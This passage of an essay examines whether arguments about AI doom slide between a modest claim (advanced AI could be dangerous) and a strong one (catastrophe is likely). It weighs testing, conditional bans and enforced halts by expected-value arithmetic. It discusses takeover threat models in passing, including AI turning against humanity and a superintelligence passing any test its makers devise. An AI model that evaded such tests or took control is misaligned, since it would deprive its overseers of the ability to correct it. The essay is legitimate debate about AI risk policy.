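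The same person must also make both claims. If one campaigner says 5% and another says 95%, they disagree, and neither has slid. Shackel has since argued against this defence, saying that people who declare their adherence to one doctrine can share the blame, because some of them advance the bold version under cover of others who defend the modest one. That is fair when they do share a doctrine. But Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, so he can hardly be providing cover for Yudkowsky. Barnett and colleagues, who wanted to answer the AI safety community as a whole, found that it had no standard argument and no single unifying text.

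Shackel's 2005 paper goes further and allows a whole theory to qualify just for having a dull, defensible core surrounded by exciting claims that are harder to defend. Most sciences fit that description. Cosmologists are sure that the universe is expanding and much less sure what happened in its first instant, and nobody accuses them of a trick. The definition is too broad to support much of an accusation against anyone.

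### Barnett's accusation

In May 2025 David Gross posted George Eliot's chapter about self-repairing machines on LessWrong, under the title *AI Doomerism in 1879*. One reader, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, doubted that the details of modern machine learning are the main reason people think doom is probable. A commenter replied that a much simpler argument was compelling, namely that it seems dangerous to create minds far cleverer than ours. No technical fact about current systems had changed this commenter's estimate of our chances more than this argument had.

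Barnett answered that there seemed to be a motte-and-bailey here. He did not dispute the modest claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, and thought it needed little evidence, much like the claim that aliens or large-scale human cloning might be dangerous. He thought the strong claim, that doom is likely, needed much stronger evidence.

The next reply in *AI Doomerism in 1879* suggests that the commenter was not sliding from the modest reading to the strong one. The commenter said that many arguments beyond the simple one justified additional and more confident concern. Somebody who thinks that extra confidence needs extra arguments is keeping the readings apart. The commenter also discussed which evidence to trust, saying that if someone warns you of a flood, you want to know how sure they are of the direction it is coming from, and it doesn't much matter how well they understand hydrodynamics.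 Barnett's suspicion was still reasonable, because the commenter had called the simple argument compelling without saying how far it had persuaded them.

Another commenter thought the concepts available in the nineteenth century could reasonably lead someone to put the chance of doom above 5%, but probably not above 50%, and "definitely not >90%". Facts about machine learning, the commenter thought, could then move the estimate to either side of 50%. The commenter didn't think the chance was above 50% but was still very concerned. This is almost exactly the distinction between the modest and strong readings, and people had been arguing about different claims for a good part of the thread. Barnett had already drawn a similar distinction by explaining that he was using "belief in AI doom" to mean the belief that doom is more likely than not.

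A commenter also asked Barnett for specific people or public statements that he meant to criticise. He replied that people were reading him uncharitably and restated his view about what persuades most "AI doomers", but named no one. Elsewhere in the thread he quoted the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and pointed out that its prediction that everyone will die contains no hedging. He was using the quotation to show that their confidence depends on modern techniques. It doesn't also show a slide, because it makes only the strong claim. For that, he would need a second passage in which Yudkowsky or Soares defended only the weaker claim and then went on as if they had defended the stronger one.

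Barnett's other argument in the thread is better. Suppose abstract reasoning brings someone's estimate of the danger to 5%, and watching deep learning raises it to 95%. Most of their worry comes from deep learning, so they should discuss that with people who disagree. If their estimate was already 95% before deep learning, deep learning can't be the reason. Asking someone when their estimate rose, and why, is a good way to find out which bridging premise they rely on, whether or not they have slid from the modest reading to the strong one.

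Garrett Baker, another commenter, replied that a number can rise without any change in how dangerous someone thinks AGI is. Suppose a person has always thought that doom is 90% likely if AGI arrives soon, and ignore the risk if it arrives later. If they think there is a 5% chance of AGI arriving soon, and then a run of benchmark results raises this to 90%, their estimate of doom goes from

> 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% to 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

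Barnett objected that expecting AGI soon doesn't by itself justify a high estimate, since it was always reasonable to expect it eventually. Baker is right about the overall risk, because an early arrival leaves less time to solve alignment. But an early arrival doesn't support the strong reading, which already assumes that somebody builds the agents before alignment is solved, so the person in the example still has to justify the 90% they started with.

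Baker also thought that deep learning had never been central to Yudkowsky's case. He searched Arbital, a website that hosts many of the older arguments, and found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function". A different commenter described the case as the claim that AI will go well only if somebody has a detailed theory of how to put human values into a form a machine can optimise, and that deep learning is on course to produce superhuman ability without one. Together, these claims form a substantial bridging premise. People can dispute it, but anyone who states it is not relying on the simple argument alone to get to 95%.

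### Three writers who keep the readings apart

Carlsmith's remark about playing with fire is background to his report, and he never uses it to support a high estimate of the risk. His estimate comes from a separate argument with six premises, and in 2021 it was only about 5%.

Amodei introduces his list of dangers with the warning that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He rejects both the view that AI systems can't turn against us, because there is nowhere for such an impulse to come from, and the view that something in the training process makes it inevitable. He defends what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimistic view. His demands are also moderate, since he wants governments to begin with limited rules that are as simple as possible and impose the least burden necessary.

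Dynomight thinks the risk is large enough to justify spending a lot of resources on it, but doesn't base this opinion on the argument about the aliens.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares are the natural people to suspect of sliding from the modest reading to the strong one, because they assert the strong reading most firmly and ask for the most drastic measures. Their work could make this slide in several places.

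The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out conditions that the text restores, somewhat as Berger and Luckmann's title did. But Berger and Luckmann's text gave up nearly everything that made their title exciting, while Yudkowsky and Soares keep their prediction and only add the conditions. The conditional prediction is still much bolder than the modest reading, and they argue for it.

Yudkowsky's TIME article first calls everyone's death the "most likely result" and later predicts it outright. Such loose wording would make it easy to slide between the two readings. Someone retreating under pressure would have softened the claim, but the note he added two days after publication is as unqualified as anything in the article.

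MIRI's *The Problem* comes closer to a slide. In one version, MIRI's researchers predict that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. The next sentence quotes the 2023 statement on extinction risk and mentions that senior researchers widely endorsed it. A hurried reader might conclude that those senior researchers also endorsed MIRI's forecast, although the statement gives no probability. But MIRI attributes the forecast to its own staff and argues for it at length without relying on the signatures. Making the forecast look more respectable by quoting the statement is a fault, but a much smaller one than defending the statement and then claiming the forecast.

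When Soares compared the situation to a car heading for a cliff, he also told the journalist interviewing him, Sigal Samuel, that his own estimate was above 95%. The comparison alone might look suspicious, because it supports stopping better than it supports 95%. But he didn't retreat to a safer number, even though one would expect that in an interview with a sceptical outsider. Likewise, when he answered Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, he offered 77% and suspected that it was too low.

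On this evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strong reading directly instead of retreating to the modest one when challenged, so they are not running a motte-and-bailey. A critic can think their defence fails without accusing them of evasion.

Slides are probably more common in casual conversation, where nobody keeps a record of both the modest claim and the strong one. *varieties of doom*, a forum essay, describes an exchange that many people who have argued about AI will recognise. Someone asks an opponent for their "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe. If the answer is a reasonable figure like 5%, the questioner asks how the opponent can justify gambling with everyone's lives, and concludes that only a monster would oppose a ban on research. The essay doesn't name anyone who does this, so it documents the slide no better than Barnett does, but it shows what a slide to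 a bold claim about policy would look like.

### Switching between kinds of harm

The main complaint in *varieties of doom* is that "doom" covers seven different outcomes, and that people move between them in a "seven way motte-and-bailey", perhaps without noticing. In the mildest, machines become better than people at everything, including friendship, and people feel useless. In another, governments find that machines make cheaper soldiers and workers than humans do, and let the population shrink. The essay compares this with American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023. A similar fall in the human population would be dreadful, but it wouldn't be extinction. In a third, a new species of intelligent machine wipes us out. Two people could both put the probability of doom at 12% and worry about different outcomes. The essay's author used to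 give that figure in private, with a caveat, but then decided to stop giving one in public until the outcomes had been distinguished.

*Levels of Doom* describes one version of this. Someone whose real worry is extinction may talk instead about existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, because it is easier to defend. But some listeners don't mind disempowerment and lose interest, so the essay recommends that people worried about extinction keep naming extinction. It finds the same habit among people who want superintelligence for its own sake but may talk in public about the abundance and stability it would bring.

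This kind of retreat barely weakens the strong reading, which predicts only that humans lose control. According to *Levels of Doom*, even if AI systems cared about humans just enough to keep some around, many of Yudkowsky's arguments for extinction would still imply that disempowerment is close to inevitable. The retreat weakens a claim about extinction much more, because arguing that humans will lose control doesn't show that anybody will die.

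### The slide in the other direction

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, by refuting the claim that doom is nearly certain and concluding that there is little to fear. Suppose someone put the danger at 10%, read an argument that raised their estimate to 95%, and then found a fatal flaw in it. They should go back to about 10%. Going below 5% would require some reason to think AI is safe, which a flaw in an argument for danger doesn't provide.

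The more careful critics don't do this. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* is a long critique of Yudkowsky's specific arguments by an alignment researcher who still puts the chance of doom at around 5%. Amodei denies that doom is inevitable but doesn't dismiss the danger. Barnett explicitly accepted the modest claim in a comment.

People who object to the whole picture are more tempted to make this slide. *My Objections* cites the economist Robin Hanson, who noticed that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders rarely bother to learn. The outsiders then attack the belief's general plausibility instead of the arguments for it. Someone who finds the idea of dangerous AI silly has little reason to distinguish a 95% version from a 5% version, and may think that ridiculing one discredits both.

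Someone would have to be nearly certain that AI is safe to defend the title of Philip Ball's essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, as it stands. His view that the AI industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity could at most weaken the case for danger. A title is a poor guide to what a writer would defend, though, as Yudkowsky and Soares's title shows. A reader in the Hacker News discussion of Dynomight's post wrote that current AI is "a fancy guessing algorithm" and not an alien with an IQ of 300, so the argument was moot. Another reader pointed out that nobody seriously claims the argument is about current language models. The first reader slid from present AI to future AI, which also dismisses the modest reading by refuting something else.

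A critic can legitimately put the risk below 5%. A commenter in the thread on Eliot's chapter guessed that most reasonable people with low estimates start at 5% or more and come down for particular reasons. They may think that companies are too rational to build something dangerous, that tests would catch any problem, that engineers have usually fixed such problems in time, or that someone could turn the system off. The commenter finds these reasons wildly overconfident, but a critic who gives them is arguing directly that the risk is small, which is all anyone can ask. Barnett and colleagues should meet the same standard, because their critics say that their work will destroy the world, and a 5% chance of that would be bad enough even if Yudkowsky and Soares have failed to show that it is nearly certain.

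### Which demands need which reading

Whether a slide matters depends on what the person wants done. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, r the share of that risk that some measure would remove, and L the size of the loss. Then the most that the measure can be worth is

> p × r × L

A measure that halves the risk is therefore worth up to 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of the loss if the risk is 5%, and up to 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% if the risk is 95%. If the measure costs less than 2.5% of the loss, the modest reading is enough to justify it. If it costs more than 47.5%, even a 95% risk isn't enough. A slide from 5% to 95% changes the decision only when the cost is between these two figures. The table gives the lowest risk at which halving it would be worthwhile.

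| Cost of the measure, as a share of the loss | Lowest risk that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 47.5% | 95% |

Testing before release is among the less burdensome proposals. It costs companies some money and delays their products by weeks or months. If the loss is the death of all eight billion people now alive, 2.5% of it is 200 million lives, and no testing regime will do comparable harm. Someone who argues for testing and mentions only the modest reading hasn't left out anything relevant to the argument, even if they privately believe the strong one.

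A conditional ban has larger drawbacks. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction, but gives no probability. Hinton and Bengio both signed it, and so could anyone who puts the risk at 10% or at 99%. A supporter needs to accept the modest reading and to believe that the reduction in risk would justify the delay, which depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. A three-year ban would be easy to justify at a 5% risk, but a ban could also last fifty years, since scientists may take a long time to agree even after somebody has found a method that works.

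An enforced worldwide halt is the most drastic of the three. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky asked governments to stop all large training runs everywhere, track the sale of chips, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary. Such a measure could kill hundreds of millions of people, so it matters a great deal whether the danger it prevents has a probability of 5% or 95%. Yudkowsky does assert a probability as high as his proposal seems to require. Someone who called for the same airstrikes but argued only that AI is risky would need a further argument.

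### Is 5% enough when everyone might die?

A common reply is that the difference between the readings hardly matters, because even a 5% risk of extinction is too high. Nobody would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths, several times the combined toll of the two world wars.

This reply is correct for most measures. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% should vote the same way on whether to require testing or impose a short ban, and they don't have to settle their disagreement about the strong reading first.

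But giving up superintelligence for a generation might mean losing far more than the afternoon a passenger usually loses by waiting for another flight. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a halt lasts for 30 years. The halt would then lose 6 million × 30 = 180 million lives, just under the 200 million it would be expected to save by halving a 5% risk. If superintelligence would prevent a fifth of deaths, the halt would lose 360 million lives, more than it would save. Halving a 95% risk would save 3.8 billion, so the halt would still be an easy choice for someone who puts the risk that high. (Strictly, the lost benefits should be discounted by the chance that AI would have gone badly, which strengthens the case for a halt even further at 95%.) These figures are invented, and nobody knows what a superintelligence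 could do for medicine. Still, a person who expects a lot from AI and puts the risk at 5% could oppose a long halt without being reckless or confused.

*varieties of doom* makes a similar point with a historical example. If someone in 1900 gave a 20% chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect, it doesn't follow that they should have supported a ban on industrial machinery, or even on private ownership of it. The example shows that a probability alone doesn't determine which policy to choose. But it somewhat favors opponents of a ban, because the climate warms slowly enough for people to respond, whereas people who have lost control of AI, in the sense that matters here, can no longer correct it.

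The essay also argues that a pause has catastrophic risks of its own. It supposes that 30 years without advanced AI would carry a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. It compares this with a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and goes on to colonise the universe, in a future worth 70% as much as ours would have been. Many readers will not want to give the AI's future any value, but the pause looks worse even if we count only people now alive. The expected loss is 14.25% of them (0.15 × 0.95) with a pause, compared with 10% without one.

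This comparison overstates the case against pausing, though. The world already has nuclear weapons, so most of that 15% may be there whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Only the wars that AI would have prevented should count against pausing. If AI would have prevented a third of them, the pause loses 4.75% of people now alive, less than half the share it saves in the essay's example. A race to build superintelligence could also start a war.

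Which reading is true still matters if we care about all future generations. People who do sometimes think the readings become equivalent, because the loss would be so large that ordinary harms no longer matter. But a war that civilisation never recovers from would lose those generations too. Suppose the halt would halve the risk from AI, but enforcing it would bring a 3% chance of such a war. If the risk from AI is 5%, the halt removes 2.5 percentage points and does more harm than good. If the risk is 95%, the halt removes 47.5 points and is well worth the danger.

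### When the reading changes which measures work

These calculations assume that a measure removes the same share of the risk on either reading, and often it won't. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might think that testing before release would catch half of the dangerous systems, removing 2.5 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts it at 95% probably thinks that a superintelligence would pass any test its makers could devise. If testing removes only a fiftieth of that risk, or 1.9 points, the person who is far more worried has less reason to want the tests.

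So a slide can lead people to the wrong measure as well as to an excessive one. A government that accepted the modest reading, and then adopted the strong one without argument, might neglect tests that would have worked and use its influence to pursue a treaty it didn't need. A campaigner could equally make the opposite error if she believes the strong reading but asks only for testing because it is easier to defend. By her own estimate, testing would leave the risk above 93%.
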